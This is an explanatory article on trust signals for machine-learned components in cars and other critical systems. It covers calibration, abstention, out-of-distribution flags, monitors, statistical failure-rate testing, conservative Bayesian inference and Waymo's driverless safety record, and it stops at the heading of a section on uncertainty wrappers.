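# Per-Prediction Trust Signals and System-Level Assurance for AI in Critical Uses

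## Two kinds of evidence about whether to trust an AI output

Engineers build machine-learned components into cars, surgical robots and drones, where a wrong output can injure someone. These components learn their tasks from examples instead of written rules, so nobody can check them line by line against a specification, and some of their outputs will be wrong. People who depend on them need evidence about when to trust them.

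A *runtime signal* is information attached to one output while the system is running, such as a score for how likely the output is to be correct, a refusal to answer, or a warning that the input looks unfamiliar. *System-level evidence* is about how often the system fails across a stated population of uses. A typical example is an upper limit on the failure rate, calculated from a large test.

Whether to act on an AI output and whether to use the system at all are separate decisions that call for different evidence. The first is a runtime decision. It recurs for every output, often several times a second, and software usually has to make it. Runtime signals inform this decision because they differ from one output to the next. The second is a release decision, which a manufacturer and a regulator make before the system goes into service and reopen when the evidence changes. It rests on system-level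 evidence because it covers outputs that do not exist yet.

### A stop-sign detector

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a simplified example. A car has to stop at every intersection with a stop sign. One component decides whether a camera image shows a stop sign.

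The example counts a failure as dangerous only if the detector misses a stop sign and nothing marks its output as doubtful. A miss with a warning does not count, because the rest of the car can still react to it. A false detection does not count either, though it makes the car brake unnecessarily. The target is a probability of dangerous failure below 0.002 per sign encountered, or fewer than two per thousand signs on average.

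That target applies to the detector alone. A silent miss does not necessarily cause a crash, because the car may have other sources of information about the junction. The example also uses a single image for each encounter with a sign, but a real camera records the sign many times as the car approaches.

### Signals attached to one image

Suppose the car nears a junction and the detector outputs "no stop sign" with a *confidence score* of 0.99. The score is meant to indicate how likely this one output is to be correct. However, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of runtime safety mechanisms, warn that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, so a raw score is not enough by itself to detect failures.

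*Calibration*, the agreement between scores and observed frequencies, gives a score its meaning. If the detector is calibrated, about 900 of every 1,000 answers that it scores 0.90 are right. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives a more general definition. Predictions p₁, …, p_d for any set of d events are calibrated on that set when they add up to the number of events that occur, or p₁ + … + p_d = y₁ + … + y_d, where yᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if not. The usual definition applies the same test only to groups of outputs that share a score.

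The designers may decide that a score below 0.95 is too low to act on. If an image of a sign half hidden by a branch scores 0.70, the detector withholds its answer, which is called *abstention*. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives the standard formal version, in which a model f is paired with a selection function s, and the pair outputs f(x) when s(x) = 1 and nothing when s(x) = 0. The *answer rate* is the share of inputs that the system answers, and the *accepted-error rate* is the share of those answers that are wrong. A stricter threshold lowers the answer rate, and if higher scores go with fewer errors, it lowers the accepted-error rate too.

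An *out-of-distribution flag* is a warning that an input seems unlike the data used to train the model. In the car, a program might compare recent images with the training images and raise the flag when snow covers most of the view. But Ferreira and colleagues point out that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are not. The sign detector may correctly read a clean sign against a snowbank that raised the flag, then miss an ordinary sign on an ordinary street where the program raised no flag.

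A *monitor* is a component that turns these signals into action. It checks inputs, outputs or behaviour at runtime and can trigger a *fallback*, which is whatever takes over after an abstention or alarm. The car's monitor could be a small separate program that reads the score, the flag and the GPS position. Kläs and colleagues list these fallbacks: slowing down, asking the driver to take over, switching to a less capable algorithm with a proven safety record, and a "minimal risk" manoeuvre such as a controlled stop.

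### Evidence about the whole system

A failure rate is meaningful only if the conditions it applies to are stated. The *operating conditions* are the inputs and circumstances for which the system is approved; for the stop-sign detector, they are public streets in Germany. The car industry calls these the "operational design domain", and BSI's vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists limits on environment, geography, time of day and road characteristics as typical contents.

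*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data on which a system was built or tested and the data it meets in use. For example, the German authorities might redesign the stop sign, or the car might cross into France. Kläs and colleagues treat both cases as departures from the approved conditions. Shift can also happen well within the approved conditions. If the testers collected their images in summer, driving in Germany in January is a shift, even on approved streets.

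The makers assemble their evidence in a *safety argument*, a structured case that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. (Standards and papers also call it an assurance case or safety case.) It links claims to evidence and to explicit assumptions. The detector's top claim would be that silent misses stay below 0.002 per sign on public streets in Germany. Beneath it, in the structure that Kläs and colleagues propose, sit narrower claims:

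- the makers derived the 0.002 properly from the safety target for the whole car;
- the detector misses few enough signs in testing;
- the car rarely leaves its operating conditions;
- the runtime warnings catch a known share of the misses;
- the test images carry correct labels.

Regulators are starting to ask for arguments of this kind. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a manufacturer must demonstrate that its system poses no unreasonable risk and must keep monitoring performance after deployment. The rules centre on a safety case within defined operating conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), and they cover only systems that can perform the entire driving task. They do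 not cover a stop-sign detector that only alerts a human driver. The UN regulation is not yet binding. The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft in July, and it will be considered adopted after six months unless there are enough objections.

### "Confidence" and "coverage"

Two words cause a lot of confusion because people who produce runtime signals use them differently from people who run safety tests.

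A confidence score describes one output, whereas a *confidence level* describes a bound estimated from a sample and expresses how well the procedure guards against a lucky sample. In the stop-sign example, the required confidence level is 0.9999, so the detector may miss at most 148 of 100,000 test images that all contain a stop sign. The allowed rate, about 0.0015, is below the target of 0.002 because a detector whose true miss rate was 0.002 must pass less than once in 10,000 tries. A higher confidence level would reduce the number of misses allowed but would not change the score on any image.

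The two kinds of evidence can appear in one statement. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes the "uncertainty wrapper", a layer around a model that estimates how likely the current output is to be wrong and gives the estimate as an upper bound at a requested confidence level. In "at most a 1% chance of error, at a confidence level of 0.9999", the 1% is the bound on the chance that the output is wrong, and 0.9999 is the confidence level for that bound.

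Neither number measures how much to trust the reasoning that relies on it. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) distinguishes statistical confidence in a piece of evidence from confidence in the chain of argument that uses it. For example, a statistical confidence level of 0.9999 doesn't show whether the 100,000 images resemble German streets.

"Coverage" is even more ambiguous, with three common meanings. In work on abstention, it is the answer rate, so a detector that answers on 97,000 of 100,000 images has a coverage of 97%. In conformal prediction, which outputs a set of candidate answers instead of a single one, coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. If a sign reader outputs sets such as "stop or give way" and 95% of its sets include the right sign, its *set coverage* is 95%. *Selective Conformal Risk Control*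 (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) combines the two methods and uses the word in both of these senses in its introduction.

Safety engineers use "coverage" in yet another sense. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car driven by a neural network, with a separate monitor that could trigger emergency braking. They define coverage as the number of crashes the monitor prevented, divided by the number the network would have caused on its own, so it depends partly on whether the braking succeeded. The *detection rate* is the share of the model's dangerous failures that a monitor catches, whether or not a crash is then prevented. If a sign detector misses 200 signs and the monitor warns about 85 of them, the detection rate is 42.5%.

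More coverage is therefore not always better. When abstention is the only warning, loosening the threshold raises the answer rate but can lower the detection rate, because some of the newly accepted answers may be wrong.

### What a score of 0.99 claims

Suppose a detector outputs "no stop sign" with a confidence of 0.99, and there is in fact no sign. This does not show that the score was right, because a score of 0.60 would also have been consistent with that outcome. A miss would not have refuted the score either, since 0.99 allows for one error in a hundred predictions.

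The table compares two imaginary detectors on images to which both give a score of 0.99. Detector A is calibrated. Detector B is overconfident, and only 95% of its answers at that score are right. The counts are illustrative, typical values.

| Images scored 0.99 | Wrong answers, detector A | Wrong answers, detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50 |

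The records are most likely identical after ten images but easy to tell apart after a thousand. Testers therefore estimate calibration by grouping outputs with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with its accuracy, because each input typically has only one observed outcome, as *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) notes.

More data about the single image would not help. A typical detector is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer for the same image, and that answer is either right or wrong. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates the general point with rain. Perhaps each day has a 50% chance of rain, or perhaps half of all days were chosen at random long ago to be wet. No record of the weather could distinguish these two possibilities. But a record can refute a forecaster whose predictions do not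 match the average outcome over a large enough group of days.

The 0.99 describes a class of images, and the choice of class matters. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) explains that a calibrated score is the probability of an outcome *given that the algorithm assigned this score*. The image also belongs to other classes. Suppose 50 of detector A's 1,000 images were taken in fog, and those 50 contain 7 of the 10 errors. The score is still calibrated over the thousand, but 14% of the answers are wrong in fog, against about 0.3% elsewhere. A tester can split the images by weather, then by hour, then by road type, but the groups soon become too small to give reliable error rates.

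A detector can give calibrated scores and still fail completely. Suppose 200 of 100,000 road images contain a stop sign, and a broken detector outputs "no stop sign, 0.998" for every image. It is right 99,800 times, exactly as often as its score implies, but it misses every sign. The score measures what fraction of such outputs are correct, while the safety target concerns what fraction of stop signs the detector silently misses.

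Abstentions, flags and alarms need the same kind of checking. A tester can learn very little about a monitor from one alarm on one missed sign. Estimating its detection rate takes many missed signs, and estimating its false alarm rate takes many correct outputs. The detection rate is hard to estimate for out-of-distribution flags. Kläs and colleagues observe that developers can count false alarms on images sampled from inside the operating conditions, but have no representative sample of everything outside them. They recommend using such flags but doubt that a quantitative argument can count their benefit. The benefit of a GPS check that detects when a car has left Germany is easier to quantify, because fleet data show how often cars cross the border.

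### What a failure rate leaves open

If a detector meets its target of a failure rate below 0.002, its makers can expect fewer than 200 silent misses over 100,000 stop signs, but the rate doesn't identify which signs will be missed. Höltgen makes the same point about calibrated predictions, which give the number of events "without telling you which ones". The rate is the same for a car in sunshine and a car in fog, so the software can't use it to decide to brake at one junction and not at the next. That decision requires information that varies from image to image.

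A miss at an empty farm crossing also counts the same in the miss rate as one outside a school. Höltgen shows that correct totals let a decision-maker predict the overall outcome when the events in each total matter equally. When they do not, the counts have to be right separately for each level of consequence. Whoever decides on release may therefore want the miss rate at busy junctions as well as the average.

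The runtime signals also affect the release decision, because a miss with a warning is not a dangerous failure and does not count against the 0.002. A monitor that catches some of the misses therefore lowers the rate the makers have to defend, by an amount that depends on its detection rate.

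## Setting a failure target and testing the system against it

A claim that a detector silently misses fewer than two stop signs in a thousand must be based on a test. In five steps, the makers name the dangerous failure, set a tolerable probability for it, define the population of uses, draw a sample from that population, and compute an upper bound on the failure rate. The last step is the easiest to check, but even a correctly computed bound is worthless if the sample doesn't represent the population.

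### From a hazard to a sample

Defining the failure includes deciding what counts as one trial. For the stop-sign detector, the failure is a silent miss, and a trial is one encounter with a sign. Forty frames of the same sign have the same glare and faded paint, so they are closer to one trial than to forty.

The tolerable probability comes from the safety target for the whole car. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a common way to derive it. Engineers list the hazards, then draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. They use the tree to divide the tolerable accident rate among the components. Suppose a car may run at most one stop sign in 100,000, and that when the detector misses a sign, the car's map also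 lacks it one time in 200. The detector may then miss at most one sign in 500, a probability of 0.002. Engineers have to measure the map's figure at junctions where the detector failed, because a temporary sign at roadworks may be both hard to recognise and absent from the map.

Someone still has to choose the tolerable accident rate, because statistics can't determine it. Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators apply. British law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means weighing further reductions against their cost and effort. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Dong and colleagues favour average human performance as the standard for machine-learned systems.

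Defining the population requires both the approved operating conditions, which determine what inputs can occur, and the *operational profile*, which determines how often each kind occurs. Suppose a detector misses 0.001 of signs by day and 0.004 by night. If 30% of real encounters happen at night, its overall miss rate is 0.0019, barely inside the target. A test set with only 5% night images would give an estimate of about 0.0012, and adding more images in the same proportions would not correct the error.

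The sample therefore has to follow the profile, and the trials have to be independent of each other and of the training data. The system must also stay fixed during the test. If the makers retrain the detector on a miss and rerun the same images, the second run is not a valid test, because the training data now includes one of those images.

### When the test finds no failures

Let p be the highest failure probability that the makers will tolerate. A system that fails with probability p passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want that to be unlikely, say no more than α, so that a system this bad rarely gets through:

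(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves the zero-failure rule:

n = ln(1/α) / p

The confidence level is 1 − α. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is 2.996, so the required number of signs is about 3 divided by the target p. For p = 0.002, the system must handle about 1,500 signs without a silent miss.

A stricter failure target increases the number of test signs needed much more than a higher confidence level does. Raising the confidence level from 95% to the 99.99% used in the stop-sign example increases the requirement from 1,500 signs to about 4,600. Keeping it at 95% but cutting the tolerable miss rate by a factor of ten, to 0.0002, increases the requirement to 15,000.

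A detector that misses 0.002 of signs has about a 5% chance of passing the test at 95% confidence. If a company submits twenty such detectors, it should expect about one to pass, even though that one is no better than the rest. A pass therefore does not mean that the miss rate is below 0.002 with 95% probability.

### When failures occur

A zero-failure test is cheap but harsh. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.001, twice as good as the target requires, has only a 22% chance of getting through 1,500 signs without a miss. Testers who expect a few failures can plan for them with the binomial distribution. If k failures occur in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves

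Σ (n choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summing from i = 0 to k

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures when the true rate is p. The solution is the highest rate that the test result does not rule out, because a result this good would be too unlikely at any higher rate. When k = 0, the formula reduces to the zero-failure rule. The allowance of 148 misses in 100,000 images in the stop-sign example is a limit of this kind.

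The table shows what each extra permitted miss costs for a target of 0.002 at 95%, and what it buys.

| Misses allowed | Signs needed | Chance that a detector with a true miss rate of 0.001 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 22% |
| 1 | 2,370 | 31% |
| 2 | 3,150 | 39% |
| 5 | 5,260 | 57% |
| 10 | 8,480 | 77% |

Every row limits a bad detector's chance of passing to 5%, but a good detector is more likely to pass the longer tests. The testers have to choose the row in advance. If they start with 1,500 signs, see a miss and carry on to 2,370, a bad detector has two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing can exceed 5%.

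### Miles needed to bound a death rate

Two misses in a thousand is a loose target by the standards of road safety. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same mathematics to deaths. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013 over nearly three trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, the zero-failure rule gives 2.996 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

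That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record and shows only that the cars are no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to show that a fleet is 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles to match it, at 95% | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
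|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The same hundred cars would need about five centuries to drive eleven billion miles. The human benchmark would also change in that time, since the American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles as recently as 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show safety before release by test-driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries. The distances in the table are easier to reach for injuries than for deaths, and a large fleet in service has since reached those for injuries.

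### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Software engineers had met the same obstacle decades earlier. If a flight-control program may fail at most once in a billion hours, the zero-failure rule requires three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy or 340 years for a thousand copies. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods could not establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year and called such requirements "ultra-high reliability". In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the claims that anyone can justify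 scientifically as "relatively modest".

Redundancy is one of two shortcuts that Butler and Finelli reject in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If three separately written programs each fail once in a thousand hours, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion hours. But programmers who work apart can still make mistakes on the same hard case, so the failures may not be independent. To rule that out by experiment, testers would have to measure how rarely the programs fail together, which takes the billions of hours that redundancy was supposed to save. Butler and Finelli add that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to let engineers assume it. The same difficulty arises when a separate monitor guards a neural network.

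The other shortcut is to extrapolate with a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to a program's falling failure rate as developers fix faults, then extends it. Butler and Finelli found that these models do not remove the need for excessive testing. Zhao and colleagues give a reason that applies especially to machine learning: the failure rate can trend downward even though some updates are not improvements. The latest update, which is the one on the road, may have raised the failure rate sharply, but the model's forecast will not change until the next failure occurs.

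Zhao and colleagues also warn against counting *disengagements*, the moments when a human safety driver takes over from a self-driving car under test. Disengagements are far more common than crashes, so they provide plenty of data. But a nervous driver may take over when nothing is wrong, and a dangerous moment that neither car nor driver notices leaves no record. As the software improves, drivers may also trust it more and watch it less, so a falling count can reflect either better driving or worse supervision.

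A program may well fail less than once in a billion hours, but a test of feasible length can't distinguish it from one that fails a thousand times as often. Any claim of higher reliability than such a test can show needs support from something besides testing.

### Starting from what engineers already believe

Bayesian inference is one way to bring in that support. An assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. Usually nobody knows enough to specify the whole distribution, so assessors often choose a convenient curve. When a test produces few or no failures, the shape of that curve can largely determine the answer.

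Zhao and colleagues use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which asks the assessor for much less. Let X be the unknown probability of a death per mile. The assessor commits to two statements:

Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ and Pr(X ≥ pₗ) = 1

Here ε is the engineering goal, θ is the assessor's confidence before road testing that the car meets that goal, and pₗ is a lower limit on X for any car, because tyres burst and engines fail even when the software is perfect. Infinitely many priors fit these two statements. The method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim under assessment, that X is at most some bound p.

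Zhao and colleagues proved that this worst prior puts all its weight on two points. It places θ on a rate x₁ between pₗ and ε, and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate x₃ above ε. After k deaths in n miles, and for any p above ε, the probability that X ≤ p is at least

θ·x₁ᵏ(1 − x₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / [θ·x₁ᵏ(1 − x₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − θ)·x₃ᵏ(1 − x₃)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

With no deaths, the worst case has x₁ = ε and x₃ = p. A good car then only just meets the goal, and a bad car is only just bad enough to refute the claim, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart by driving.

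In their main example, the claim is that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver, so p is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The engineering goal, ε, is a hundred times stricter, and the assessor is 90% sure that the car meets it. The odds in favour of the claim therefore start at 9 to 1, and they must reach 19 to 1 for a probability of 95%. Each mile without a death multiplies the odds by roughly e^(p − ε), so the car must drive ln(19/9) / (p − ε) miles without a death, or about 69 million. Kalra and Paddock's method requires 275 million.

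This saving depends on the assessor being confident before any testing. Those 69 million miles only raise the assessor's belief from 90% to 95%. An assessor who starts out only 10% sure needs 476 million miles, far more than Kalra and Paddock's figure. No amount of death-free driving can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it.

So the safety argument has to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues look for that justification in simple protective subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can build without machine learning and verify by conventional means. They do not expect it to come from the neural network, because nobody can yet prove that the network is correct. Among similar subsystems that passed similar checks, the starting value would be the fraction that turned out to be free of dangerous faults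 after long use. Failure-free simulation could raise this value, to the extent that the simulator can be trusted. Still, 90% is a bold number for a hundredfold improvement on human drivers, and Zhao and colleagues offer it as an illustration.

The theorem protects the assessor from hidden assumptions about the shape of the prior distribution, but not from a wrong θ. Suppose the evidence justified a θ of only 10%, but the assessor used 90% and stopped testing after 69 million miles. The report would give the claim a probability of 95%, when the formula gives only 19% with the justified θ. A careful assessor will therefore repeat the calculation with weaker priors and show how quickly the probability falls.

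After a single death (k = 1), the formula requires about 1.6 billion miles to support the same claim with the same 90% prior. The requirement is so high because the worst prior now puts the good car's fatality rate at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, where a death is nearly impossible, so the death counts heavily against the car being good.

The worst-case prior depends on the quantity being assessed, so an assessor who finds it for the average failure rate and reuses it to support a bound will get an answer that is too optimistic. In the model, each mile is an independent trial with the same risk. Zhao and colleagues leave correlated failures, such as a fault that recurs throughout a storm, to future work.

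### Weighting errors by how often their inputs occur

Verifying a simple safety subsystem does not measure the machine-learned component beside it. Dong and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the work on conservative inference, wanted to supply the missing prior knowledge about that component. Their reliability model for classifiers combines the operational profile with *robustness* evidence, measurements of how often small changes to an input change the classifier's answer.

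The model divides all possible inputs into m small cells and adds up their contributions:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, λᵢ is the misclassification rate inside that cell, and λ is the probability that the classifier gets the next input wrong. An error in a cell where no inputs fall adds nothing to λ, while a modest error rate in a cell that receives many inputs can account for most of λ.

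The assessors first make the cells small enough that, judging by the existing data, no cell should contain inputs from more than one true class. They then estimate each Opᵢ by fitting a smooth density to operational data. They estimate each λᵢ by drawing random inputs inside the cell and counting how many the classifier gets wrong. Finally, they combine the estimates, carry their statistical uncertainty through the sum, and report an upper bound.

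Dong and colleagues tried this on an artificial problem with points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. Counting every cell equally gave an average error of 0.0030. Weighting the cells by the profile raised it to 0.0049, because the errors clustered near the boundary between classes, where points were also common. The upper bound at 97.5% confidence was only slightly higher, at 0.004899, which also rounds to 0.0049.

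That bound looks far too tight. The same classifier got 1.8% of its ordinary test points wrong, nearly four times the bound. This is probably due in part to how the model handles cells that contain no data, and so have no known correct answer. It takes a majority vote among the classifier's own predictions as the answer, so a cell in which the classifier is consistently wrong scores as almost perfect. The bound accounts for noise in the estimates but not for the chance that the majority is wrong. Dong and colleagues list both the assumption that the majority is right and the assumption that the dataset follows the operational profile. The second often fails in practice, because developers usually balance a training set across classes, however often each class occurs in use.

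Photographs have too many dimensions for a full grid of cells, so Dong and colleagues compress the images to a handful of features, estimate the profile over those features, and test only a random selection of cells. In a trial with a small ground robot that reads traffic signs, training on deliberately perturbed images made its detector more robust but cut its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss of this size can leave a system less reliable overall, so robustness and accuracy should be considered together. For a safety argument, the weighted sum is most useful for showing where the errors are, and its total should not replace a bound from fresh, labelled samples.

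### Waymo's 271 million driverless miles

When Kalra and Paddock's report was published, Google's self-driving fleet had covered 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected at the human rate.

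With 180 events, chance is a minor concern. The 95% interval around Waymo's rate is roughly 0.58 to 0.78, far below the human figure. The choice of human benchmark matters more. Waymo raised it to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, drivers never report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be smaller, at about 74%, but the conclusion would hardly change.

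Outside researchers found much the same in an earlier, smaller sample. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports, removed incidents that an ordinary driver would not have reported, and found 81% fewer injury crashes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cautions that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to anyone in the crash, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed, a measure that does not depend on passengers, also fell by 82%.

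These figures cover the whole system, so they already include the benefit of every monitor and fallback that operated during those miles. Anyone who starts a safety argument from Waymo's crash rate and then subtracts the crashes its monitors would prevent is counting the same protection twice.

The record can't yet show whether Waymo's robotaxis have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison, and it does not report deaths separately. Even if nobody had died, the zero-failure rule would give an upper bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the national human rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. That national rate covers all roads, so it is only a rough guide to city streets. The 95% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death is encouraging, but it is based on about three Waymo crashes, and the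 mix of injuries and deaths may differ between robotaxis and human drivers. Waymo also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such results could support a prior in conservative inference if someone first showed that the simulator reproduces real crashes.

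New places are a harder problem because driving more miles in the old ones does not show how safe the system will be elsewhere. The comparison covers surface streets in cities with no appreciable snow. It excludes freeways, where people have 22% of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Even among the five cities, the reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate varies less between cities than the human rate does, so the percentage reduction in one city is a poor predictor of the reduction in another. An operator entering a snowy city has some useful evidence from its engineers' success in building a safe system for Phoenix, but it has no data on how the system drives in the new city.

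Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, so the 82% describes a history of different systems and may not apply to the one now on the road. Testing each new release for injuries is practical because Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week. About 800,000 miles without an injury crash, or 1.3 million with one, could show with 95% confidence that a release's injury crash rate is below the human rate. A test for deaths would take 275 million miles for each release, and the next release would arrive long before the test finished.

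Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence can carry over to a new version or a new city. Suppose the old version has completed the 69 million death-free miles from their example. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further driving. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million death-free miles of its own, and at 80% about 170 million. The 80% figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor had strong grounds for confidence in the old version's design but has only a comparison to support the new one. Because even slight doubt about an update adds millions of miles of driving, developers have a strong reason to gather evidence about each change before release. Waymo judges each release against its own safety criteria beforehand, and uses its crash record afterwards to check whether those judgements were sound.

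## Producing a trust signal for each output

Engineers can compute a runtime signal in several ways, either from the image itself or from the conditions in which the camera took it. Two of these methods can give sharply different results for the same image because they measure different things.

### Class probabilities

Suppose a sign reader has to choose between "stop", "give way" and "no entry". For each image, the last layer of its neural network outputs one number per class, called a *logit*, which can be positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

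pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The largest of these, the *maximum softmax probability*, is the simplest confidence score. If the logits are 4, 2 and 1, their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. The reader outputs "stop" with a score of 54.6 / 64.7, or 0.844.

This score costs nothing extra, since the network computes it anyway, but it is often too high. *Temperature scaling* corrects it by dividing every logit by the same number T before the softmax:

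pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

Developers fit T on labelled images kept out of training, choosing the value that makes the correct labels most probable overall. A value above 1 flattens the probabilities. If T = 2, the example changes as follows.

| | Stop | Give way | No entry | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4 | 2 | 1 | |
| Softmax | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.52 |
| Softmax with T = 2 | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 | 0.91 |

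The last column is the *entropy*, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which measures how widely the probability is spread. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and ln 3 (about 1.10) when the three classes are equally likely. Unlike the maximum probability, entropy also depends on how the rest of the probability is divided among the other classes. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have the same maximum as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but the first set has an entropy of 0.67 and the second has 0.95.

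Dividing by T never changes which class comes first, so the reader makes as many mistakes as before. Because T is a single number, it can only correct confidence on average. If the reader is badly overconfident in fog and about right in sunshine, the fitted T will be wrong for both.

Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, cite a 1970 result that the largest class probability is the best possible score for deciding when to abstain, if the probabilities are calibrated. They must be calibrated for each input, not just on average. The broken detector described earlier, which gives every image a score of 0.998, is calibrated on average, but its score is useless for choosing which images to withhold.

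### Disagreement and novelty

A single network gives no indication of how much its answer depends on accidents of training. To find out, developers can train M copies from different random starting points and run all of them on each image. If copy m outputs probabilities p⁽ᵐ⁾, and p̄ is their average, the *ensemble disagreement* is

H(p̄) − [H(p⁽¹⁾) + … + H(p⁽ᴹ⁾)] / M

Suppose the copies' average output is 0.5 for "stop" and 0.5 for "give way". If every copy outputs 0.5 and 0.5, the disagreement is 0, and the image is probably ambiguous, perhaps because a branch hides half the sign. If half the copies give "stop" a probability of 1 and the other half give "give way" a probability of 1, the disagreement is 0.69, and the training data did not determine the answer, though more data might. The entropy of the average is the same in both cases.

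Training and running ten copies takes about ten times as much computation as one, which matters in a car that processes many images a second. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* adds that ensembles generally come with no statistical guarantee. The copies also learn from the same data, so they can all make the same mistake.

Another limitation of softmax is that it always divides the probability among the classes in the training set. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a network that learned to label street scenes from a dataset with no category for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, none of the available labels is correct, but their probabilities still add up to 1. Novelty scores are meant to detect such inputs.

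One of them, the *energy score*, uses the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards:

E(x) = −ln[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

For logits of 4, 2 and 1, the energy is −4.17. Logits of 0, −2 and −3 give the same softmax probabilities, but their energy is −0.17. Networks tend to produce larger logits for images like those they were trained on, so a higher energy suggests an image less like the training images. The formula does not guarantee this tendency.

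The *Mahalanobis distance* looks inside the network instead. Let h(x) be the list of numbers, or features, that a hidden layer computes for image x. Developers calculate the average features μ_c of the training images in each class c, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around those averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

D²(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

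The matrix makes the distance relative to normal variation. If a feature has a standard deviation of 2, a deviation of 2 adds (2/2)² = 1 to the score. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the same deviation adds (2/0.5)² = 16. (This assumes that the features vary independently.)

Both novelty scores need only one pass through the network, a little arithmetic and some familiar images for setting a threshold.

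### The uncertainty wrapper

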